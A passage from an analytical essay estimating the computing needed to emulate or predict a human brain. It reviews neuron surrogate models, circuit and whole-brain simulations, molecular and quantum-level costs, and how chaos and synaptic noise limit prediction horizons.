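Carlsmith's figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain assumed a network of this size, but the size may only reflect that this kind of network suits the problem badly. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, tested this by designing a copy that works more like a neuron. Each input leaves a trace that fades over time. A small artificial network uses these traces and the current contents of about 20 memory units, which fade at different rates, to update the units. The model then computes the spike probability from the updated units.

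| Model copying the layer 5 cell | Adjustable parameters | Spike AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Seven-layer network | About 10 million | 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard network for sequences | 266,000 | 0.991 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 0.992 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,100 | 0.992 |

The version with branches adds up the inputs on each short stretch of dendrite, then combines these sums in a more complicated way. An even smaller version, with 5,329 parameters, also passed the accuracy threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues had set. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues ignored which synapses were neighbours. To copy this cell, the model therefore needed information about roughly where each input arrived, but not hundreds of compartments, each with its own channels.

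Spieler and colleagues also report the operations needed for each test sample. If a sample lasts 500 milliseconds, as in training, the 8,100-parameter version needs about 3.7 × 10^7 FLOP per second of simulated time. Running it for the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take

16 × 10^9 neurons × 3.7 × 10^7 FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

For 10^11 neurons, the total is 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than 1/500 of Carlsmith's figure for the seven-layer network. Both totals are rough, partly because this copy has 1,278 inputs and a cortical neuron can have 10,000. Even so, Spieler and colleagues' work removes most of the reason to think that dendrites raise the requirement to 10^21 FLOP/s. It also brings the estimate closer to that for level 4 of the roadmap, where updating every synapse at every step takes 10^19 FLOP/s.

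With an AUC of 0.912, the integrate-and-fire neuron ranks about 9% of the pairs of milliseconds wrongly, ten times as many as the best copies do. This gap is the clearest measured benefit of representing dendrites, but it may be an overestimate. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted integrate-and-fire models never reached their spiking threshold, which would mean that training went badly and a better-trained version might score higher.

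Spieler and colleagues raise a deeper objection to all these results. No real neuron has to imitate another neuron, so the difficulty of copying a cell doesn't show how much of its complexity the brain uses. Many of the input patterns that separate a good copy from a poor one might rarely occur in a living animal, or might change spikes that have no effect on behaviour. Like Carlsmith's hurricane example, this objection has less force when the aim is to predict one person. But the copies also inherit the errors of the compartment model they imitate, so a closer match to that model still needs checking against recordings.

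Adding ion channels can also make a model more accurate, even without dendrites. *BrainFuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained two point neurons, one leaky integrate-and-fire and one Hodgkin-Huxley, to copy the same type of layer 5 cell. Both received a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron matched the voltage more closely and predicted more of the spikes at the right time. Training networks of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons took only 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as training integrate-and-fire networks, whereas Izhikevich's counts would give a ratio of 240. The difference in training time was small because the software uses coarse time steps and approximates the functions that take the most computation.

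Chen and colleagues then used both types to predict recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, estimating the activity of some neurons from the activity of others. The Hodgkin-Huxley networks had lower errors at every size they tried. But these networks did not follow the worm's wiring, and Chen and colleagues describe the exercise as closer to black-box fitting. The ion-channel equations may have helped simply because they give a network more flexible parts.

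### Surrogates that replace part of a detailed model

A surrogate model is trained to produce the same output as a more computationally demanding model when given the same input. The leaky memory neuron is one example, and two studies from 2026 use other approaches.

Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, keep the known ion channels in the cell body and replace all the dendrites with one learned current:

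C dV/dt = I_known + f(V, z), dz/dt = g(V, z)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, V is the voltage at the cell body, and z is a small set of hidden variables that summarise the state of the dendrites. Small artificial networks learn the functions f and g from the detailed model's voltage. The resulting one-compartment model reproduced the behaviour of the many-compartment model with as little as a tenth of the computing.

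The learned current depends only on the voltage at the cell body and the hidden variables, so it can represent how the dendrites respond when the cell body becomes active. But these equations have no terms for inputs that arrive on different branches. A surrogate in a brain model would need such terms, which the leaky memory neuron already has.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether their method could discover an ion channel the model lacked. They removed the potassium channel from a simulated neuron and trained a replacement on a single voltage recording. 85% of training runs succeeded with clean data, but only 40% did with the most noise they tried. Real recordings are noisy, so fitting many cells this way would require repeated attempts and a way to recognise the failures.

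Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, started with about 2,000 detailed models of 37 inhibitory neurons from human cortex, with many alternative fits for each cell. For each of three cell types, they trained one neural operator, a network that takes a whole input signal and returns a whole output signal. Given an injected current and a description of the cell's firing properties, the operator predicts the full voltage trace. It produced 10,000 traces up to 3,640 times faster than the standard solver, which took about ten hours. These running times come from one workstation, where the solver handled one case at a time, so the saving in arithmetic could be quite different.

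They also measured how far the detailed models were from the real cells.

| Cell type | Voltage error, surrogate against detailed model | Voltage error, detailed model against recordings | Spike-count error, surrogate against detailed model | Spike-count error, detailed model against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVALB | 1.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 42.5% |
| SST | 1.9% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
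| VIP | 2.7% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 49.5% |

The detailed models are therefore the main source of error in the voltage. Running them in full instead of using the surrogate would remove only the surrogate's smaller error. Some of the detailed models' error must be ordinary variation in the cells, since Ghafourpour and colleagues had only one or two recordings of each cell to compare with the models. But they too conclude that improving the detailed simulator, or training directly on recordings, may be as useful as improving the surrogate.

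The surrogate was tested under favourable conditions, with new strengths of steady current injected into models from its training data. The detailed models also still have to be made first, and Ghafourpour and colleagues note that finding a set of good fits can take hundreds of thousands of processor hours. Nobody could repeat that for every neuron in a brain, so a superintelligence would have to share models between similar cells or find a much faster way to fit them.

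Faster fitting seems possible for some purposes. In *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026) fitted compartment models to cells in macaque retinas using a few minutes of recordings from a 512-electrode grid. The models then predicted with 90.6% accuracy whether cells would fire when several electrodes delivered current at once. Compartments are useful here because each electrode's effect depends on which part of the cell it is near. To tell whether they improve prediction, one would need a simpler model's accuracy on the same stimulation patterns.

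### Circuits and whole brains

Errors in models of single cells could cancel out or build up in a large network. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test so far, with two models of mouse visual cortex that have the same wiring and 230,000 neurons each. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, a paper on the software behind them, describes one model as having about 50,000 neurons with compartments at the centre, surrounded by simple point neurons, and the other as using a GLIF model for every neuron.

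Billeh and colleagues tested both models with stripes moving in eight directions. They compared how fast each class of cell fired, and how selectively it responded to one direction, with recordings from mice. The two models performed similarly in their distributions of firing rates, so the compartments brought no clear gain on this measure.

This result should be somewhat informative, because the wiring was the same and only the neurons differed. But comparing firing rates is a weak test, since two models can have the same average rates and disagree about nearly every spike. The team also adjusted connection strengths to match experimental data, which could hide a weakness in either type of neuron. Predicting a decision might depend on averages over many cells, in which case the test is encouraging for point neurons, or it might depend on finer patterns that the test did not examine.

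In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons using a very simple model of each one, called leaky integrate-and-fire. They set the connections using a nearly complete wiring diagram and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified other neurons that respond to sugar and that the fly needs to begin feeding. They confirmed further predictions by using light to switch on neurons in live flies. The model was accurate enough to trace these circuits even though it treats a resting brain as silent, unlike a real one.

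In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a wiring diagram to model 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The diagram does not include every property of the neurons and synapses, so they set the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, yet the model's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Knowing what a circuit is for can apparently replace some of the missing biological data. This method is easier to apply to motion detection, which has a clear purpose, than to the parts of a human brain involved in choosing a career or forming a political opinion.

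The two fly studies show that point neurons can make useful predictions when the wiring is accurate and the question is about a well-defined circuit. Neither study compared point neurons with more detailed ones, so they don't show whether adding ion channels or dendrites would improve the predictions.

Experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggest that wiring alone is not enough to predict neural activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some neurons influence others by releasing chemicals that travel outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram does not show. The measured map of influences also predicted the worm's spontaneous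 activity better than the wiring did.

Splitting each worm neuron into more compartments would not add these missing signals. A coarse model that included them, perhaps as a single number for each pair of neurons, might predict better than a detailed electrical model that left them out. The roadmap's scale makes this possibility easy to miss because it places such chemicals at level 6, below ion channels, as if a model had to include all the electrical detail first.

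Other researchers skip biological mechanisms and train networks to predict recordings directly. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) introduced a public test based on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of a young zebrafish. Entrants forecast the next half minute or so of activity. The first models were general-purpose forecasting networks with no spikes, synapses or ion channels. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish, which should let them measure how much the forecasts improve when a model includes the connections.

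Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the network could adapt to a new mouse with little extra data and predict responses to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. A superintelligence might prefer this approach because most of the learning happens once and can be reused for every individual. But the visual cortex's responses to images probably depend less on personal history than a person's decisions do.

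Models trained only on recordings also have a weakness that may not show up in a simple accuracy score. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often contain too little information to determine a model's parameters, and that tests should include responses to deliberate interference with the brain. A network could learn that two neurons usually fire together without learning which one drives the other. It would then predict ordinary activity well but fail when something unusual affected only one of them. A model with the right internal steps should do better in such cases, which is the best reason to expect emulation to have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. But this advantage would come from modelling causes accurately, and those causes may be at the level of whole cells.

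### Costs and gains side by side

The table lists these gains with rough ratios of the computation required. The ratios for moving between levels come from the roadmap's operation counts, with their arithmetic corrected. Their ranges are wide because event-driven updating greatly reduces the computation needed at level 4. A blank means no reliable measurement exists. Every gain listed is in predicting neural activity, since none of these studies measured how extra detail affects how accurately a model predicts a person's behaviour.

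| Added detail | Cost ratio | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Populations to spiking point neurons (level 3 to 4) | 2 to 10,000 | |
| Plain point neuron to one with adaptation (within level 4) | Up to about 5 per neuron, judging by the number of variables | Score rises from 70.2% to 77.6% of the noise ceiling in mouse cells |
| Integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron | 1.3 to 1.6 in training time, 240 on Izhikevich's counts | Lower error in copying a detailed cell and in predicting worm recordings |
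| Integrate-and-fire to leaky memory neuron with branches | About 14 if both update every input at every step | AUC rises from 0.912 to 0.992 in copying a detailed cell |
| Point neuron to compartment model, single cells (level 4 to 5) | 100 to 100,000 | None shown: 65.1% to 69.3%, against 70.2% for the plain point neuron, with different fitting |
| Point neurons to compartment models, mouse visual cortex (level 4 to 5) | 100 to 100,000 | Similar firing-rate distributions |
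| Electrical activity to cell chemistry (level 5 to 6) | 100 to 1,000 | |

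## What would simulating molecules cost, and what would it add?

Simulating every atom in a brain would take more computing than even a superintelligence could do in any useful time. Tracking only chemical concentrations or reaction rates takes far less. For predictions over seconds or minutes, a few extra variables per synapse may capture most of the chemistry's effects. The case for more detail is stronger for predictions over days, because learning, hormones and drugs have time to change the brain.

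### Why the cost rises so steeply

A finer model has more things to track, and it also needs shorter time steps because small things move quickly. Take a chemical diffusing across a grid. The simplest methods become unstable if the time step is longer than about

Δt = Δx² / 6D,

where Δx is the grid spacing and D measures how fast the chemical spreads. Halving the spacing therefore means eight times as many grid cells and four times as many steps, or 32 times as much computing.

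The cheapest way to model chemistry is to track concentrations. If molecules A and B bind to form AB, the model solves

d[AB]/dt = k_on [A][B] − k_off [AB],

where k_on and k_off set how readily the pair forms and separates. This takes the same work for six molecules as for six billion, but it is a poor description of six. A dendritic spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres holds only about six free calcium ions when it is at rest. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, chance encounters between so few molecules can determine whether a gene switches on or a chain of reactions at a synapse gets going.

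A model can include this randomness by counting molecules and choosing each reaction at random. If reaction j happens at rate a_j and all the rates add up to a_0, the average wait for the next reaction is 1/a_0, and the chance that it is reaction j is a_j/a_0. The amount of computing grows with the number of reactions that occur. To include space, modellers divide the cell into tiny cubes and let molecules hop between them.

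Molecular dynamics, the most detailed of these methods, tracks atoms. In each step, the program calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it, then moves every atom slightly. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so each step can cover only a few femtoseconds.

### How far atomic simulation has got

Studies of biological molecules commonly simulate tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms, and runs with millions are becoming more common, according to *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), a paper on a widely used molecular dynamics program. On 512 nodes of Anton 3, a supercomputer designed only for these simulations, a million atoms can be simulated at a rate of 100 microseconds of simulated time per day (Shaw and Moraes, *Anton 3*, 2021). At that speed, one simulated second takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

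More processors make it possible to simulate more atoms, but they do much less to shorten those 27 years, because each step depends on the one before. The largest runs therefore cover many atoms but only a short span of simulated time. OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a simulation of 466 billion atoms of water on more than 9,200 nodes of its Frontier machine. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, 2026) describes scaling a materials-science program to 45,000 GPUs. At the density of water, a trillion atoms would fill a cube about two micrometres across, smaller than the cell body of a typical neuron.

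Each neuron's average share of a 1.4-litre brain is about 16,000 cubic micrometres, including the surrounding fluid and supporting cells. That volume contains roughly 1.6 × 10^15 atoms. If each 512-node Anton 3 machine handled a million atoms, simulating one neuron for one second would take 1.6 billion machines 27 years, even if passing data between the machines took no time. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) gives the power of each chip as 360 watts. The chips for that one neuron would draw about 300 terawatts, roughly fifteen times humanity's total energy use.

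Better hardware could enormously reduce the power and the number of machines needed, but the speed of light would still limit real-time simulation. A processor would have to finish each step in a few femtoseconds, and light travels only about a micrometre in that time. Processors further apart than that could not exchange results between steps. An atomic simulation would therefore run slower than real time however many processors it used, so even a superintelligence could not use one to predict what someone will do tomorrow.

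Ordinary molecular dynamics also leaves out chemical reactions, because its force rules keep the bonds between atoms fixed. Researchers can now train neural networks on quantum calculations to predict the forces instead, so bonds can break and form. *SO3LR Tauri* (Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of such models covering 85 elements. These models take 0.7 to 3.2 microseconds of GPU time per atom per step, hundreds of times as long as a node of Anton 3 takes with simpler force rules.

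Even these models are approximate. Kabylda and colleagues list reaction barriers, the energy that molecules need before they can react, among the things that still need work. Reaction rates depend exponentially on these barriers, so at body temperature an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a barrier changes the calculated rate about tenfold. A brain simulation that includes every atom could still get the chemistry wrong, and a much simpler model that uses measured reaction rates might give better predictions.

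### A bacterium simulated through its life

The most complete simulation of a living cell so far is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the cell from birth to division, including its growth and the copying of its DNA. The simulation represents metabolism with concentrations, gene expression as random reactions in small cubes, and the chromosome as a flexible chain.

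*QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports that simulating 50 cells took 15,000 GPU-hours. Simulating each cell's 105-minute life took four to six days on two GPUs. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the length of the simulated cell cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one.

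This result is good evidence that a model can leave out atoms and still reproduce a cell's behaviour, at least for something as broad as the timing of division. But the team repeatedly checked the model against experiments and refined it, so the close match was not a pure prediction. An average over 50 cells is also weak evidence of how well the model would predict a single cell.

Attempts to simulate the same bacterium with molecular dynamics have covered far less time. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a starting model of the cell and its surrounding water, with more than six billion atoms. To reduce the computation, they merged small groups of atoms into 561 million beads. Their software could not yet run a model that large, but they hoped to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future. BioExcel's *Whole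 cell model to probe interactions at many distances and timescales* describes software improvements that allowed a scaled-down cell to be simulated for 100 nanoseconds, about one sixty-billionth of the bacterium's life.

A coarser approach takes much less computing than any of these. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a review of bacterial models, describes an earlier simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The simulation divided the cell's workings into 28 modules and updated each one every simulated second, using both known mechanisms and empirical rules. Simulating one division took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide.

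| What the model tracks | System | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with one-second steps | One *M. genitalium* cell | About 1 second on 128 processor cores |
| Mostly concentrations and random reactions | One JCVI-syn3A cell | 55 to 82 seconds on two GPUs |
| Atoms with fixed bonds | One million atoms | 27 years on 512 Anton 3 nodes |
| Atoms with bonds that can break | One million atoms | At least 22 million years on one GPU, with one-femtosecond steps |

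### From a bacterium to a brain

The JCVI-syn3A simulation gives a rough idea of what this kind of model would need for a brain. It used about 300 GPU-hours per cell to cover 1.75 hours, so keeping up with one real cell would take the equivalent of

300 / 1.75 ≈ 170 GPUs.

The cell is 400 nanometres across, with a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres. A neuron's share of the brain is about 480,000 times larger. If the computing grows in proportion to volume, then

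170 × 480,000 ≈ 8 × 10^7 GPUs per neuron

8 × 10^7 × 86 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^18 GPUs per brain.

Assuming each GPU can perform about 10^13 FLOP/s at the precision used in scientific work, the brain would need about 7 × 10^31 FLOP/s. This is probably too high, because GPUs rarely reach their peak speed and neurons do not copy their DNA. Simulating DNA copying nearly doubled the running time until the team moved it to a separate GPU. On the other hand, a human neuron has about forty times as many genes as this bacterium and a far more complicated shape.

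The result is within a factor of 100 of the roadmap's 10^30 FLOP/s for level 9, which tracks where protein complexes are inside each cell, and far below the 10^43 for level 10. The level 10 estimate combines a count of whole molecules, most of them water, with femtosecond steps that only the atoms inside them need. The model of Stevens and colleagues has about 63,000 proteins and protein complexes. At the same density, a human brain would have about 3 × 10^21. Tracking each one as a single particle, with microsecond steps and the roadmap's 1,000 operations per update, would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP/s. Most of the gap between levels 9 and 10 therefore comes from tracking water and the vibrations inside molecules, which are among the details a brain model is most likely to be able to average over.

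### What chemistry changes over seconds, hours and days

Over a few seconds, the most important chemical change at a synapse is probably short-term plasticity, the synapse's temporary response to repeated use. Sandberg and Bostrom note that models usually represent this with one to three extra variables per synapse. Suppose each of 10^15 synapses has three such variables and receives one spike per second, and each variable takes ten operations to update. That adds 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a few times what the rest of an event-driven level 4 model requires.

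Neuromodulators act over longer distances. Simulations suggest that neurons can detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away, and that half of it is gone after about 100 milliseconds. Researchers knew of more than 200 neuromodulators by 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling all their interactions is "probably crucial" because they affect mood, learning and perception. This does not require tracking individual molecules. On the roadmap's 10-micrometre grid, 200 chemicals with 100 updates per second and ten operations per update would need

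1.4 × 10^12 × 200 × 100 × 10 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is less than the 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed for neurons with five electrical compartments each. The harder problem is finding out how each type of neuron responds to each chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely leave out neuromodulation, and that tracking these chemicals across a living brain is even harder than recording its electrical activity.

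Over hours and days, the network itself changes. Lasting memories generally depend on neurons switching on genes and making new proteins, so a model that has to form memories needs some version of these processes. But simulating such slow changes need not take much computing. Updating 20,000 genes in every neuron once a minute, at 1,000 operations per gene, would take only about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

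Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could ignore the growth of new neurons. The rest of the body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so modeling hunger or stress hormones would add little to the computing cost.

These sums come to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with the roadmap's 10^25 for level 6, which updates every substance 10,000 times a second. The lower total assumes that someone has found adequate summary rules and that slow processes don't depend on fast ones the model leaves out. The second assumption fails in some cases. For example, whether a synapse strengthens permanently can depend on a pulse of calcium that lasts a fraction of a second.

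Drugs are hard to model with summary rules, as they are with threshold models, but only a small part of the brain model may need molecular detail. A superintelligence could simulate the drug binding to one receptor atom by atom, work out how the receptor's behaviour changes, and apply that change to every copy of the receptor in the brain.

The superintelligence could find rules for learning in a similar way. A spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres has about three times the volume of the minimal bacterium, so simulating its chemistry for an hour might take about 500 GPU-hours. Ten thousand such runs would take 5 million GPU-hours, or about two days on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The superintelligence could then train a surrogate on the results and use it at every synapse, for every person it wanted to model. To run the simulations, it would need to know the relevant reactions and their rates, many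 of which nobody has measured.

### The argument that molecules do the computing

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that counting neurons badly underestimates the brain's computing power, because the proteins inside them also process information. Sandberg and Bostrom summarise his estimate as up to 10^17 protein molecules and 10^23 operations per second. The protein count looks too low, since the density of proteins in the minimal bacterium implies about 3 × 10^21 in a brain. The operation rate looks too high, because if each operation erased even one bit, the brain would need about 300 watts under Landauer's principle, and it uses 20 watts.

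Thagard is right that proteins respond to signals and affect what neurons do, but thousands of them can work together to set one quantity, such as the strength of a synapse. In 1999, for example, the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla and his colleague Ravi Iyengar modelled signalling pathways found in neurons and showed that feedback between them can create a switch with two stable states, so that a brief signal has a lasting effect. Chemistry can therefore store information that a purely electrical model would miss. But once researchers know the switch is there, a program could approximate it with one variable and a threshold.

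Whether such shortcuts work throughout the brain depends on how independent the chemical pathways are. Carlsmith expects slow signalling to add little to the total computation. Many pathways at the synapse appear redundant, which supports him, since a model might need only their combined effect. Stevens and colleagues are more wary of simplifying, because they argue that processes in a cell are connected across a hierarchy of scales and that separating them introduces errors. They concede that it would be better to simulate the parts of a cell separately if they turn out to act independently, but say that finding this out requires simulating the whole cell too.

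Zanichelli and colleagues propose a comparable test for brains. They want researchers to collect molecular, structural and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then use models to find out which details matter. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much simulating chemistry would improve predictions. Including neuromodulators and some learning rules would probably help, because they change behaviour in ways that an electrical model with fixed synapses cannot reproduce. Tracking individual proteins throughout the brain seems a much worse use of computing power.

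### Quantum proposals

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If this were true and those effects also influenced behaviour, an ordinary computer might be unable to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has about 10^16 microtubules. If each held one quantum bit and they all acted together, describing their joint state could take 2^(10^16) numbers, far more than any ordinary computer could store.

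A 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski assumes only ordinary computing in microtubules. He treated their protein units as bits that switch about every nanosecond. With roughly 10^19 bytes in the brain, that gives 10^28 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom object that if microtubules could compute this much, we would hardly need a large brain that uses so much energy. Energy use is an even bigger problem for the estimate, because the brain would need at least 30 megawatts if each operation erased one bit. The estimate could be right only if almost all the switching were reversible, and then much of it might have no lasting effect on what neurons do.

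In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in the brain could survive for only 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds before their warm, wet surroundings disrupted them, a process called decoherence. That is at least ten orders of magnitude shorter than a spike. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had analysed a different model from the one Hameroff and Penrose proposed. Using their own assumptions, they calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and they suggested that ordered water and charged particles around the microtubules might protect the states for longer. Even if they are right, a state that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second would matter for predicting a person's behaviour only if it affected when neurons fire, and their calculation does not show that it does.

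## How far do noise and missing measurements limit prediction?

Noise and chaos almost certainly prevent an emulation at any level of detail from predicting a brain's exact activity for more than a fraction of a second. They interfere much less with predicting how likely a person is to act in a given way. The shortage of measurements from living brains probably limits that kind of prediction more than noise and chaos do.

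*Predictability in the large* (Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, 1996) points out that forecasters can predict the weather about ten days ahead in temperate regions, but nobody can predict how the wind will blow on a street corner from one moment to the next. Whether a system is predictable therefore depends on which feature we want to predict and how large an error we will accept. Likewise, whether a person accepts an offer is easier to predict than the exact sequence of spikes in their brain, and a superintelligence would usually care only about the decision.

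### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that processes touch signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to, and to a detectable rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network.

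If each of those 28 spikes caused 28 more, activity would grow out of control within a few steps, so something must limit it. A simple model shows how inhibition could do this. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated networks of up to 100,000 integrate-and-fire neurons that inhibit one another, and deleted a single spike. The neurons that should have received it were slightly less inhibited, so they fired a little more and inhibited others in turn. About one extra spike made up for the missing one, and the average firing rate returned to normal almost at once. But within milliseconds, the pattern of which neurons fired when was completely different from that in an undisturbed run.

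London and colleagues calculated that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, because the timing of single spikes is too unreliable. Precise timing could still carry information if many neurons fired together and produced large, fast jumps in voltage, but such jumps were very rare in their recordings. If they are right, a model could get nearly every spike time wrong and still predict behaviour well.

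### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny errors in its state grow exponentially. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give a formula for how long a forecast of such a system stays accurate:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here t is the prediction horizon, δ is the error in the measured starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which small errors grow, so a small error becomes about 2.7 times larger in every period of length 1/λ.

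In Monteforte and Wolf's network, the effect of a missing spike grew at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the average firing rate. With 10,000 inputs and one spike per second, λ would be 9,000 per second. Suppose the starting error is a thousandth of the acceptable error. Then

t = ln(1,000) / 9,000 ≈ 0.00077 seconds, or 0.77 milliseconds.

If the starting measurement is a thousand times more accurate, Δ/δ rises to a million and the horizon lengthens to 1.5 milliseconds. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 0.77 milliseconds, because the horizon is proportional to the logarithm of Δ/δ. Forecasting one second ahead would require a starting error about 10^3,900 times smaller than the acceptable error.

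Errors probably grow more slowly in a real brain, because spikes in this model take effect instantly and real ones take time to arrive and act. But even if errors grew a hundred times more slowly, a thousandfold better measurement would extend the prediction by only 77 milliseconds.

The formula does not apply to very small disturbances in this network. Monteforte and Wolf found that these die out, and only disturbances above a certain size make the network diverge. They picture each possible course of activity as running inside a narrow tube. A good enough measurement would place the model in the right tube, where it would stay. But the width of the tubes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KN), where K is the number of inputs per neuron and N is the number of neurons. If that rule holds at the size of a human brain, the brain's tubes would be about 9,000 times narrower than those in a network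 of 10,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each. Real synapses often fail to transmit a spike, and a single failure is sometimes enough to knock the network out of its tube.

Whether tiny errors die out also depends on how the model neurons start a spike. An integrate-and-fire neuron fires the moment its voltage reaches the threshold, whereas a real neuron's voltage accelerates upwards first. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) used a neuron model that includes this upswing and found ordinary chaos, in which even the smallest errors grow. The networks lost roughly one bit of information about their starting state per spike per neuron. To keep track of a network, an observer would have to collect new data at least that fast, which is about 11 gigabytes per second for 86 billion neurons firing once a second. Storing that much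 data would be easy, but collecting it would require sensors throughout a living brain.

Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, then varied how sharply the spikes begin. With sharp onsets, the network was nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos when an input reached a neuron during its upswing. They think real cortical circuits work this way, though their networks remained chaotic at any sharpness if excitation was strong enough. Firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly differed between the two kinds of chaos. Two models can therefore match a brain's firing rates equally well but differ greatly in how fast their errors grow, which is another weakness of comparing models by firing rates alone.

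### Noise that better measurement cannot remove

The horizon formula assumes that the only error is in the starting state. But new random disturbances constantly affect real neurons, and the largest seem to come from synapses. A synapse often releases no chemical when a spike arrives. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50% for synapses between certain large cortical cells in brain slices, and an estimate of about 10% for the same kind of synapse in a living brain. Synapses also occasionally release chemicals without a spike, and ion channels open and close partly at random.

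Nolte and colleagues put these sources of noise into a detailed model of a small block of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state and started two runs from it with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the shared starting state had no detectable effect.

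They also ran the model with the same random numbers each time and added one extra spike. The runs still diverged, although more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. The rat model is therefore chaotic as well as noisy, and the chaos amplifies the effects of the noise.

Synaptic noise alone made the runs diverge almost as fast as all the noise sources together, while ion-channel noise alone made them diverge much more slowly. Nolte and colleagues estimate that any further source would have to shift voltages by more than about 1 millivolt to speed up the divergence. A molecular model could predict which synapses fail to transmit only if someone had measured the positions of the molecules involved. Without those measurements, it could reproduce only the statistics of the noise, which a point-neuron model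 can do with a random number generator.

Some unpredictability remains even after averaging over many neurons. The firing rate of the whole block of 31,346 neurons diverged rapidly between runs, as did the voltages of single cells. But the block is a tiny part of a brain, and fluctuations might cancel out across many blocks.

### How much of the noise reaches behaviour

A single neuron can sometimes change what an animal does. In 2008, experimenters trained rats to respond whenever they felt a weak electrical stimulus in the barrel cortex. When the experimenters then made one neuron fire a short train of spikes, the rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, but on average the neuron triggered a response in only 5% of trials. Inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory neurons, whose effects were weak.

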